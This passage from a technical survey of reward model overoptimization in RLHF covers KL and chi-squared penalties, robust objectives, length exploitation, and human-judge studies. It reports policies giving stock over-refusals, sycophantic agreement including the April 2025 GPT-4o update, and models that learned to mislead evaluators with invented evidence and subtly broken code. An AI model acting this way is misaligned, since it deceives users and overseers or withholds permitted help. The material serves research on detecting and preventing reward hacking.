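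Pythia's scores on random tokens looked normally distributed, as did Starling's scores on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues gave the Llama result more weight because a chat model is a more realistic reference policy than random tokens.

Sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, so the experiment also used a search that changes tokens step by step to raise Starling's score. The best text it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the reference policy, Llama 2-chat, which would write that text with a probability of only about $e^{-1340}$. A policy that gave this text 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and an average score only about 0.02 higher. With the same 13.35 nats, a policy could give only the highest-scoring one in 600,000 of Llama 2-chat's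 ordinary answers, which would raise the average score far more.

The search covered only a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, so it could have missed a heavier tail. If the tails are light and errors are independent of utility, the decline that Gao and colleagues saw should not have happened. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error depends on utility, because a policy that seeks high errors may produce features that people dislike. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open models.

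### Why KL divergence is a poor measure of harm

The comparison of best-of-n sampling with reinforcement learning showed that KL divergence includes changes unrelated to reward. It can also be very small for a change that matters. Suppose training raises the rate of dangerous answers from 1 in 10,000 replies to 1 in 100. The KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.036 nats. Now suppose each reply has 100 places where the policy chooses between two equally good synonyms, and training moves each choice from 50/50 to 90/10. This change is harmless, but its KL divergence is about 37 nats, a thousand times as much. A penalty strong enough to prevent the first change would also block almost every harmless change of style.

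When a policy acts many times, small changes in its actions can also add up. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a policy to give insulin to simulated diabetes patients, using a proxy reward that penalized the cost of insulin. The policy gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, so their individual actions stayed close, but over time the patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range.

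Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare *occupancy measures*, the distributions of situations and actions that policies produce. For a chatbot that writes a single answer, this is the same as the distribution of answers, so the distinction doesn't matter. It will matter more as developers train language models on long conversations and tasks with tools.

### Penalizing rare answers more heavily

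Laidlaw and colleagues also propose replacing KL divergence with the *χ² divergence* (chi-squared divergence):

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - 1\right]$$

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, while χ² averages the ratio itself. An answer whose probability rises from one in a million to 10 percent adds 1.15 to the KL divergence and 10,000 to χ². In the heavy-tail table, KL divergence falls toward zero down the rows, but χ² rises from about 100 to 10,000.

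The advantage of χ² is a guarantee that needs only the correlation $\rho$ between proxy and true reward under the reference policy. Scale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under that policy. The proxy then equals $\rho R + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,W$, where $R$ is the true reward and $W$ is an error uncorrelated with it. A policy can raise the average of $W$ by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Solving for the true gain gives

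$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac1\rho\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}\right)$$

Laidlaw and colleagues maximize the proxy reward minus a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. If their lower bound on the improvement in true reward is above zero, the policy is certainly better than the reference, but training may not get the bound above zero.

The χ² divergence also leads to a different path. The policy with the highest proxy reward for a given χ² multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows linearly with its score and drops answers that score below a cutoff. In the three-answer example, the best policy on this path gives the good answer 98.5 percent of the time and the bad one 1.5 percent. Its gold reward is 0.96, compared with 0.40 on the KL path. The example favors χ² because the only serious error affects a very rare answer.

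The measured advantage on language models is much smaller. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model on a small reward model's scores and evaluated it with a larger reward model. The table shows the median and standard deviation of the true reward over five random seeds, using the best coefficient for each penalty.

| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Reference policy, before training | 16.37 |
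| No penalty | 9.16 ± 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 ± 0.27 |
| χ² penalty | 16.94 ± 0.07 |

Each penalty prevented a severe loss. Their results differ by only 0.13, less than the variation between KL runs, although the χ² runs were more consistent. The larger reward model is also an imperfect measure of quality, since a policy could exploit it too with enough optimization.

In the insulin simulation, training with a KL penalty on individual actions gave a true reward of −73,400, slightly worse than the reference policy's −72,600. Using a χ² penalty on occupancy instead gave −47,600, close to the −43,400 of a policy trained directly on the true reward.

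Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpen the guarantee. They consider every true reward that has the correlation $\rho$ with the proxy and train the policy against the worst one. With $G$ for the proxy gain in standard deviations, the worst case is

$$\rho\,G - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - G^2}$$

Because it subtracts $G^2$, this objective does not penalize the part of the drift that the proxy gain accounts for. If $\rho = 0.59$, $\chi^2 = 0.25$ and $G = 0.5$, the earlier bound guarantees a gain of 0.16 standard deviations and the new one guarantees 0.30.

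Liu and colleagues tested the method in five settings, including language model training with a 70-million-parameter proxy and an 8-billion-parameter judge. Their policies did better than those from Laidlaw and colleagues' method under the worst-case reward and remained competitive under the actual reward. The method therefore mainly protects against the worst case. It also requires a value for $\rho$, which nobody knows in practice. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the highest worst-case return, which was 0.4 for the language model.

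### Stopping at a target reward

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) swap the roles of reward and KL divergence. They first find the *proxy point*, the value of the proxy reward beyond which further increases lower quality. They then train the policy to reach that value, but not exceed it, while staying as close as possible to the reference policy. The weight on the reward rises while the proxy reward is below this target and falls once it is above.

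Moskovitz and colleagues ran experiments with GPT-2 on everyday dialogue, using one reward for overlap with a reference reply and another for matching its intent. They measured text quality by averaging other automatic metrics. As either reward increased on its own, quality rose and then fell. The best targets for the two rewards together differed from the points where quality peaked for each alone, so a developer cannot simply find each reward's limit in isolation. They report that the constraints improved evaluation performance.

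With a single reward model, the method can reach only policies that the KL penalty can also reach, because the policy with the smallest KL divergence for a given average reward is also exponentially tilted. The constraint therefore only helps choose where to stop, and a developer has to query the true judge during training to find that point. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses this one-reward version as a baseline. With several reward models, the method also adjusts the weights between them, which can lead to different policies.

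### Hedging against a wrong reward model

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also train against a worst case. They allow the true scores of the answers to a prompt to differ from the proxy's by a total of at most $\delta$. Standard distributionally robust optimization (DRO) maximizes the lowest reward the policy could get under these scores, whereas Wang and colleagues minimize the largest *regret*, the gap in reward between the policy and the best policy for the same scores.

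Suppose two answers have proxy scores of 1 and 0.8, and $\delta = 1$. DRO splits the probability 50/50, because it penalizes concentration on any answer, regardless of how the proxy ranks it. The regret method splits it 60/40, so it still favors the answer with the higher proxy score. With a very small $\delta$, both methods always choose the first answer, and with a very large one, both approach an even split. In training, the regret method adds a bonus to the proxy reward of sampled answers.

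Wang and colleagues do not penalize KL divergence but use it to set the budget $\delta$, which grows as the policy moves away from its reference. For every positive $\lambda$, the average size of the reward model's error under the optimized policy satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|\hat r - r| \;\le\; \frac1\lambda\Big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{\lambda|\hat r - r|}\Big]$$

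where $\hat r$ is the proxy and $r$ the true reward. The last term depends only on the reference policy, so it stays constant as the policy moves. For a heavy-tailed error, this term is infinite and KL divergence gives no limit on the error, in agreement with Kwa and colleagues.

The experiments used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy and a proxy that agreed with the gold model on 85.7 percent of pairs. No run used an explicit KL penalty. The comparison included GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each answer against others to the same prompt. It also included *InfoRM* (2024), which trains the reward model to filter out information irrelevant to human preferences, and the behavior-supported method, which discourages answers unlike those of the reference policy. The table shows each method's highest average gold reward over five seeds, as a gain over the initial policy.

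| Method | Peak gold gain | Proxy gain at that point | KL divergence at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| Average of several reward models | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Average minus their disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| Behavior-supported regularization | 0.96 | 2.83 | 42 |
| InfoRM | 0.87 | 2.90 | 45 |
| DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Regret method | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |

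Only the regret method reached a higher peak than plain PPO or GRPO, and it beat GRPO by about 13 percent. All the other safeguards lowered the peak, but they may still be useful if they slow the decline afterwards.

Wang and colleagues used the gold model to calibrate the regret method's starting budget and tune its other settings, which would be expensive with human judges. They also showed the gain with only one small policy and one main proxy. A simpler version of the method, which gives the whole bonus to a single sampled answer, peaked at 1.17, below PPO. Implementation details therefore matter about as much as the choice of objective.

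### When the brake prevents harm

A KL penalty prevents harm when the reward model overrates only answers that are rare under the reference policy, the overrating is limited, and the coefficient is large enough to stop the policy before its gold reward peaks. The penalty does little against a bad answer that the reference policy already gives often. It also cannot prevent harm that requires only a small change in probabilities, as when the dangerous answer went from one reply in 10,000 to one in 100.

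The effect of a given $\beta$ depends on the scale of the reward model's scores, so some developers adjust $\beta$ during training to hold KL divergence near a target, which depends on how much preference data they have. Kwa and colleagues warn that this may not be safe in long training runs, because the policy can keep changing at a fixed KL divergence. It can raise its proxy reward by making its exploits more extreme, and once that reward is large, it gives up less reward by letting ordinary answers get worse than by exploiting less often.

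If Gao and colleagues' result holds, no KL penalty coefficient can raise the highest gold reward that a given reward model and optimizer can reach. In the earlier example with invented coefficients, a penalty that settled the policy at 1 nat would give a gain of 0.60 standard deviations instead of the peak of 1.08. To get more than 1.08, a developer would have to change the curve with a better reward model, more comparisons, or an objective that uses the proxy's scores differently.

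## Overoptimization when people are the judges

The gold rewards in the last three sections mostly came from large reward models. Only a few teams have paid people to judge a series of increasingly optimized policies. In their experiments, human approval also rises at first and then falls. An answer can also win a person's approval without serving that person's interests, a problem that is hidden when the judge is synthetic.

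### Labelers and increasingly optimized summaries

Stiennon and colleagues ran such a test in 2020. They trained policies with PPO, each with a different KL penalty coefficient, against an early version of their reward model. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with those the Reddit posters had written. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry formula to convert reward model scores into predicted preference rates, which they compared with the labelers' actual choices.

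Light optimization improved the summaries, as the reward model predicted. With more optimization, the labelers' preference fell further below the prediction, and eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preference. One of the policies reached a KL divergence of about 250 nats, far beyond the roughly 10 nats that OpenAI later gave as the typical turning point for reinforcement learning on such tasks.

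This is direct human evidence of overoptimization, but it is one curve for one reward model, so we can't tell from it how the peak moves with more data or a larger reward model. People also judged summaries that the researchers had selected by best-of-n sampling. When the researchers selected by ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, the preference rate peaked sooner and much lower than when they selected by a reward model. The final policies were trained against a later reward model. Labelers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the posters' own summaries 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a supervised model ten times its size.

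### Two reward models from one set of human choices

Bai and colleagues also tested for overoptimization without collecting new human comparisons. They split their existing comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then optimized policies against one, the *train* model, and scored them with the other, the *test* model. With 52-billion-parameter reward models, the two scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the train model gave the policy a higher average score than the test model did. They repeated this with policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and found that larger reward models were more robust.

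The judge in this experiment is a model, though it was trained on human choices. The test model can reveal errors that come from the particular comparisons in the other half of the data, but not errors common to both halves, such as the crowd workers' preference for answers with dead links. Bai and colleagues therefore call the experiments inconclusive. The gap between the two scores probably understates overoptimization.

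In the same runs, the proxy reward grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ for much of training. KL divergence grows with the square of a small change to the policy. Bai and colleagues argue that the reward grows in proportion to the change itself, because nobody has optimized the initial policy for reward. They take this linear relationship as a sign that most of RLHF training stays close to the initial policy.

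The straight line alone does not prove this, because with normally distributed proxy scores, the best policy under a KL penalty gains proxy reward in proportion to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ at any distance from the initial policy. The relation also covers only the proxy reward.

Bai and colleagues then had crowd workers compare snapshots of a policy taken during training, and expressed the results as Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. A reward model score that is one point higher predicts a lead of 174 Elo points, or a 73 percent chance that a person prefers the answer. The Elo scores from crowd workers rose significantly during training but did not match the reward model's predictions. Bai and colleagues attribute a significant part of the mismatch to the policy's answers moving away from the reward model's training data.

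Crowd workers also compared two policies to test a remedy for overoptimization. The first policy used a reward model trained on about 44,000 comparisons of answers from the early models. The second used a reward model trained on the same number of comparisons, divided evenly among answers from the early models, answers selected by best-of-n sampling, and answers from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. The workers clearly preferred the second policy. Unlike the synthetic experiments on retraining in rounds, this test used human judges and equal amounts of data for both policies.

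### Human and simulated annotators compared

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, ran the same training with human labels and with simulated ones. Their starting policy was LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, fine-tuned on 10,000 demonstrations. It wrote pairs of answers to 10,000 further instructions, and three kinds of annotator chose between them:

- Sixteen crowd workers, whom the researchers picked from 34 candidates because they agreed with the researchers' own choices more than 70 percent of the time.
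- GPT-4 with a single fixed prompt.
- A pool of 13 simulated annotators, built from different models and prompts, with a quarter of the choices flipped at random to imitate human inconsistency.

The researchers trained reward models on each set of labels, then optimized against them with increasing numbers of PPO steps and increasingly large samples. The same kind of annotator that supplied the labels then compared the policy's answers with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model. Having people judge one policy on 805 instructions cost $242.

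With human labels and human judges, the win rate rose with proxy reward up to a point and then fell. The noisy simulated pool reproduced this pattern. The single GPT-4 prompt did not, and under it best-of-1,024 appeared much better than PPO, which the human results contradicted. The ordinary test of agreement with human labels did not reveal this problem. The simulated pool without the random flips agreed with the majority vote of three people 65 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for one of the GPT-4 prompts and 66 percent for another person.

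Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels cause part of the overoptimization. They measured inconsistency as how often one annotation differs from the majority of three others. It was 0.35 for people, 0.43 for the noisy pool and 0.1 for the GPT-4 prompt. Overoptimization was strongest with both the 13 annotators and the random flips, but it also seemed to occur with the flips alone.

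Label noise cannot be the whole explanation, because Gao and colleagues found overoptimization with noise-free labels. Best-of-1,024 reaches a KL divergence of only about 6 nats, so the policies trained on GPT-4's consistent labels may not have reached their peak.

Human judges also compared policies trained on the different labels:

| Policy | Labels used for training | Human win rate against Davinci003 |
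|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | none | 44% |
| PPO | people | 55% |
| Best-of-16 | people | 51% |
| PPO | single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| PPO | noisy simulated pool | 43% |

Labels from the noisy pool were a better imitation of human labels for studying overoptimization, but training on them produced a policy no better than the starting one. Each win rate has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so the 5-point advantage of human labels over GPT-4's is probably real but not certain.

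### Answer length

Overoptimized policies tend to exploit a few features repeatedly. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, offer a general hypothesis for why this happens. A reward model reduces many qualities of an answer to one number, and a feature that is easy to detect, such as length or a polite tone, can dominate that number. Producing more of that feature is easier for the policy than giving better answers.

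Length is the feature researchers have studied most closely. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO on three data sets: human comparisons of WebGPT's answers, technical questions from Stack Exchange with upvotes as labels, and RLCD, a set of conversations in which a language model deliberately wrote better and worse answers. They grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and measured how much the proxy reward rose within each group. The rest of the gain came from the policy's shift to longer answers.

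They then replaced the reward model with a formula that measures only length:

$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length of } y}{L} - 1\right|$$

The score is highest when the answer has the target length $L$, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack Exchange and 120 for RLCD. Another baseline drew eight answers from the starting policy and kept the longest. The table shows win rates against the starting policy.

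| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of proxy gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, PPO with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, PPO with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

A reward that ignores an answer's content therefore did as well as the learned reward models. However, the judges were language models imitating annotators, and Singhal and colleagues warn that they may themselves favor longer answers. The 2 percent figure for WebGPT is also uncertain, because few optimized answers were as short as the original ones, which left little to compare. With a KL penalty three times as strong, the lengths overlapped more and the share was 15 percent.

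Training on the length formula changed more than the length of answers. On WebGPT, the length-trained policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56 percent of comparisons, while the longest-of-eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48 percent. Without a KL penalty, the length-trained policy averaged 167 tokens and won 53 percent. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty prevents repetitive padding, so the policy has to reach the target length with more descriptive text.

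Changing PPO shortened the answers but never brought them back to their original length. The reward models are largely the cause. The WebGPT reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Balancing the training data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones removed the correlation, but it also reduced accuracy from 61.5 to 52.6 percent. That is close to chance, so the reward model had apparently learned little besides length.

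Length matters less when people are the judges, at least for summaries. Stiennon and colleagues found that differences in length explained about a third of the advantage of their 6.7-billion-parameter policy over the supervised model of the same size. After they corrected for length, labelers still preferred the policy's summaries to those written by the original posters about 65 percent of the time. They had selected posts whose original summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long, which left the policy little room to exploit length.

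The crowd workers in *AlpacaFarm* also liked longer answers. They gave the 7-billion-parameter PPO policy a win rate of 55 percent against Davinci003, compared with 53 percent for ChatGPT, probably because the researchers had told ChatGPT to stay under 1,000 characters. The starting policy's answers averaged 278 characters and best-of-16 answers averaged 570. When asked for the five most common causes of stress, the starting policy listed five in one sentence, and the PPO policy wrote a numbered list with an explanation for each. The longer answer may well be more useful, so length alone does not prove that the policy exploited the judges.

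Public leaderboards have the same weakness. Lambert describes how Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two anonymous answers. That version wrote long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji and took second place in April 2025. The model Meta released ranked far down the list. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers, a 7-billion-parameter model appeared to beat GPT-4, and the benchmark's developers later added a correction for length.

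### Stock refusals

Bai and colleagues found a different exploit when they trained for harmlessness as well as helpfulness. Many early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed even slight displeasure. A refusal is easy to learn and scores well on harmful requests. In one 52-billion-parameter run, the policy's harmlessness scores were in the upper tail of those in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary range. Bai and colleagues concluded that the policy was overoptimized for harmlessness and underoptimized for helpfulness.

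The labeling instructions contributed to this. For the harmlessness data, crowd workers tried to provoke bad answers and chose the *more* harmful of each pair. The reward model could therefore learn from this data what to avoid, but not how a good answer to a harmful request differs from a flat refusal. Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

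### Agreement with the user

*Sycophancy* is the tendency to affirm a user's belief even when it is false or unwise. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimization makes it worse. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let $p$ be the probability that the reference policy agrees with it. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing answers, where $r$ is the proxy reward and $\beta$ the KL penalty coefficient, and let $m_0$ be the same average over all other answers. Under the best policy for that penalty, the probability of agreement changes by

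$$\frac{p\,(1-p)}{Z}\,\big(m_1 - m_0\big), \qquad Z = p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0$$

Agreement therefore increases exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. With a strong penalty, this happens when agreeing answers score higher on average. With a weaker penalty, the exponential gives more weight to the highest scores, so a few agreeing answers with very high scores can be enough to increase agreement. The same holds for best-of-n sampling, where the weight depends on an answer's rank.

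In an example with invented numbers, the reference policy agrees with a false belief 40 percent of the time and corrects it otherwise. The reward model gives every correction a score of 1. It gives nine in ten agreeing answers a score of 0, but one in ten is so warm and fluent that it scores 3. Corrections therefore have the higher average score, 1 compared with 0.3. Light optimization reduces agreement, to 35 percent with $\beta = 2$ and 17 percent with best-of-4. Stronger optimization increases it, to 79 percent with $\beta = 0.5$ and 93 percent with best-of-64. A developer who tested only light optimization would conclude that training reduces sycophancy.

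Shapira and colleagues note that the effect nearly vanishes when the reference policy is confident, because $p(1-p)$ is then close to zero. This is true only for moderate optimization, since a large enough $m_1$ can still make a rare answer common.

Optimization can amplify a bias but does not create it, so the difference in scores must come from the reward model, and ultimately from raters who favor answers that agree with their views. Shapira and colleagues derive a measure of this bias in the labels that predicts when the reward model will favor agreement over correctness. In their computational experiments, reward models favored agreement on a nontrivial share of benchmark prompts, and the bias changed the policies' behavior in every configuration they tried. The experiments did not measure how often real raters reward agreement.

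The formula also leads to a correction that subtracts a fixed amount from the score of every agreeing answer. The smallest amount that keeps agreement from increasing is $\beta \log(m_1/m_0)$. In the example with $\beta = 0.5$, this is 0.86 points, and agreement stays at 40 percent. Among policies that agree no more often than the reference policy, the corrected policy is the closest to the uncorrected one in KL divergence. To use the correction, developers need a reliable way to detect both the user's belief and agreement with it.

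### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, to a very large number of users. It completed the release the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In an exchange that Lambert reproduces, a user said they felt like both a god and a prophet, and the model called this "incredibly powerful."

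OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, followed on May 2, 2025. OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

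Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those of the model's behavior, looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reaction over the testers' impression, which it later called the wrong decision.

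By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes had each looked beneficial on their own but together may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favor agreeable answers. Lambert goes further and describes the rating signal as overpowering the main one. His intuition is that reinforcement learning always improves whatever is easiest to improve.

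Neither of OpenAI's posts describes an experiment that removed one change at a time, gives the weights of the reward signals, or reports how far the policy had moved from its starting point. Nobody outside OpenAI can therefore tell how much the ratings contributed, or whether a shorter training run with the same signals would have avoided the problem.

The episode also differs from the summarization experiment, in which labelers liked the overoptimized summaries less. The A/B testers liked the sycophantic model, so a plot of their approval during training would not have shown a peak. The ratings came from users judging whether an answer pleased them, and the A/B test measured much the same thing among similar people.

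### Approval and correctness

Gao and colleagues acknowledged that synthetic experiments leave out this gap between what people approve and what is good for them. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier summarization project where the gap appeared. Its labelers preferred summaries that copied sentences from the source, and the trained model learned to copy a lot. The labelers rated its summaries highly, but the researchers thought they were fairly poor.

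Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the gap (this is a different team from the one that trained ten reward models with flipped labels). They distinguish the true reward $R^*$, the human rating $R^{\text{human}}$ and the training reward $R^{\text{train}}$. The total error splits into two parts:

$$R^{\text{train}} - R^* = \big(R^{\text{train}} - R^{\text{human}}\big) + \big(R^{\text{human}} - R^*\big)$$

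The difference between $R^{\text{train}}$ and $R^{\text{human}}$ is the reward model's error in predicting people's judgments, and the difference between $R^{\text{human}}$ and $R^*$ is the error in those judgments. More comparisons can reduce the reward model's error but not the error in people's judgments.

To measure $R^*$, the researchers needed checkable tasks. They used QuALITY, which has questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, and APPS, which has programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. On QuALITY, the model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The researchers fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on demonstrations, then trained them with PPO. For the questions they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of these arguments and one on general votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming they rewarded any program that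 passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with only a few simple tests of their own.

Human evaluators then judged the answers from before and after PPO without knowing which was which. For the questions, 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per answer. For the programs, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per answer and could run the code. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each data set and paid a bonus for correct judgments. They counted a false positive when an evaluator accepted a wrong answer, but only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

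| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward from two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

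Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. If it had not changed, practically the whole rise in approval for programming would have come from wrong programs. For the questions with the Arena reward, wrong answers would have accounted for about 8.4 of the 9.4 percentage points. With the other question reward, evaluators would have accepted wrong answers about 11 points more often and correct ones about 5 points less often. Their error rate of 58.5 percent is worse than the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

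With 250 questions, the difference between two approval rates has a standard error of up to about 4.5 points if the two sets of judgments are independent. The 6-point rise could be due to chance, but the 14-point rise very likely isn't. The false positive rates are based on fewer questions, but they rose much more.

The evaluators' comments show how the trained models persuaded them. On the questions, the models cherry-picked or invented evidence and made consistent arguments that were untrue or contained subtle causal errors. On the programming problems, they wrote partly wrong programs that passed the evaluators' own tests, were harder to read, and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually check for. Nobody had designed the training to produce this behavior.

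Three minutes is very little time for a passage of 5,000 tokens, and people can do better, since QuALITY's correct answers come from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. But giving labelers more time does not necessarily prevent the problem. The people whose judgments were used to train the argument-based reward model also had no time limit, and the false positive rate still rose by 24 points. The models were small, and both tasks had answers that the evaluators could in principle have checked. On an open-ended task, the researchers could not have told whether the rise in approval reflected a real improvement.

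Wen and colleagues also tested whether a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, could detect the misleading answers. The method had been nearly perfect (AUC 0.993) on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when the prompt contained a trigger. It did no better than chance on the models that had learned to mislead through ordinary RLHF.

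## Whether the reward model or the optimizer held back gains on open-ended tasks

Training on human preferences improves open-ended answers up to a point and then makes them worse, whether people or models judge them. An inaccurate reward model is the obvious explanation, but a badly tuned optimizer or a lack of room for improvement could also keep gains small. Studies that change one component and hold the rest fixed help separate these explanations.

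### Whether the gains leveled off

Meta's *Llama 2* chat models went through five rounds of preference training, with new human comparisons collected between rounds. By the scores of Meta's own reward models, the chat model overtook ChatGPT in both helpfulness and safety after the third round. Those reward models might favor a policy trained against them, so Meta also had GPT-4 compare the final version with ChatGPT, and the Llama model won more than 60 percent of the time. In the first four rounds, Meta fine-tuned the policy on the highest-scoring of many sampled answers. It added PPO only in the last round.

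People judged only the major versions. They preferred the final 70-billion-parameter model to ChatGPT on 36 percent of about 4,000 prompts and called another 31.5 percent ties. There is no human win rate for each round, so it is unclear whether human approval was leveling off. As the models improved, annotators more often said that two answers differed negligibly or that they were unsure which was better. The remaining improvements may have been small, but good answers are also harder to tell apart than mediocre ones.

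A policy's win rate against a fixed opponent flattens even when the policy improves steadily. If each round of training raises its Bradley-Terry score by 1.10, the policy beats its starting version 75 percent of the time after one round, 90 percent after two and 96 percent after three. The gains shrink from 25 points to 15 to 6.

Experiments with simulated judges give mixed results. Wolf and colleagues found that gains flattened after about three rounds of retraining, while Asghari and colleagues achieved much larger gains with the same number of comparisons by updating the reward model continuously. Gains from one frozen reward model clearly stop eventually, but the evidence that preference training plateaus in general is much weaker.

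### Better reward models with the same optimizer

If the reward model is the limit, a better one should improve results with the same optimizer. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at Skywork AI tested this in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They trained eight reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 26 million comparisons. On an internal test set, three of them matched people's choices 71.0, 75.6 and 81.2 percent of the time, compared with 74.3 percent for GPT-4o acting as a judge.

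The researchers then trained two open language models by reinforcement learning, using two of the company's older reward models and two of the new ones. The table shows each policy's average score on four chat benchmarks.

| Reward model used in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Older, 8B | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Older, 27B | 34.4 | 49.0 |
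| New, 4B (75.6% human agreement) | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| New, 8B (81.2% human agreement) | 40.9 | 52.3 |
| The developers' own chat version | 40.2 | 51.2 |

Changing only the reward model moved the average by 9.3 points for Llama and 6.4 for Qwen. With the oldest reward model, reinforcement learning left Llama worse than supervised fine-tuning alone did. The older 27-billion-parameter reward model scored slightly higher on RewardBench than the new 4-billion-parameter one (94.3 against 93.4 percent) but produced worse policies, so accuracy on a single benchmark again predicted the outcome poorly.

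Language models judged these chat benchmarks and supplied most of the labels for the new reward models, so some of the gain may reflect preferences shared by the judges and labelers. The training prompts came from the company's own pool of preference data, which may also have favored the new reward models. Only one comparison links agreement with humans to benchmark gains, because the reinforcement learning runs did not use the model with 71.0 percent agreement. The other two models differed by 5.6 points in agreement, and benchmark scores were 2.7 and 2.1 points higher with the one that agreed more.

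The new reward models use the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so their advantage comes mainly from the comparisons they were trained on. Adding 12 million unfiltered public pairs to the researchers' starting set barely changed the reward model's average benchmark score. To improve the data, the researchers first had human annotators label pairs, checking facts with search engines and having a language model run code to see whether it worked. Language models then labeled more pairs, using the human examples as a guide. Over eight rounds, the average score of an early version rose from 73 to 83. When language models and a reward model filtered the pairs without human guidance, the score reached only about 74.

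In a separate test, human labels made without extra information or tools improved the starting reward model by 0.4 points, while the full procedure improved it by 3.2. Careful labeling therefore mattered more than whether a person did it. People also agreed with 92 percent of the pipeline's label reversals, which suggests that public preference data contain many clear mistakes.

### Reward model gains that did not reach the policy

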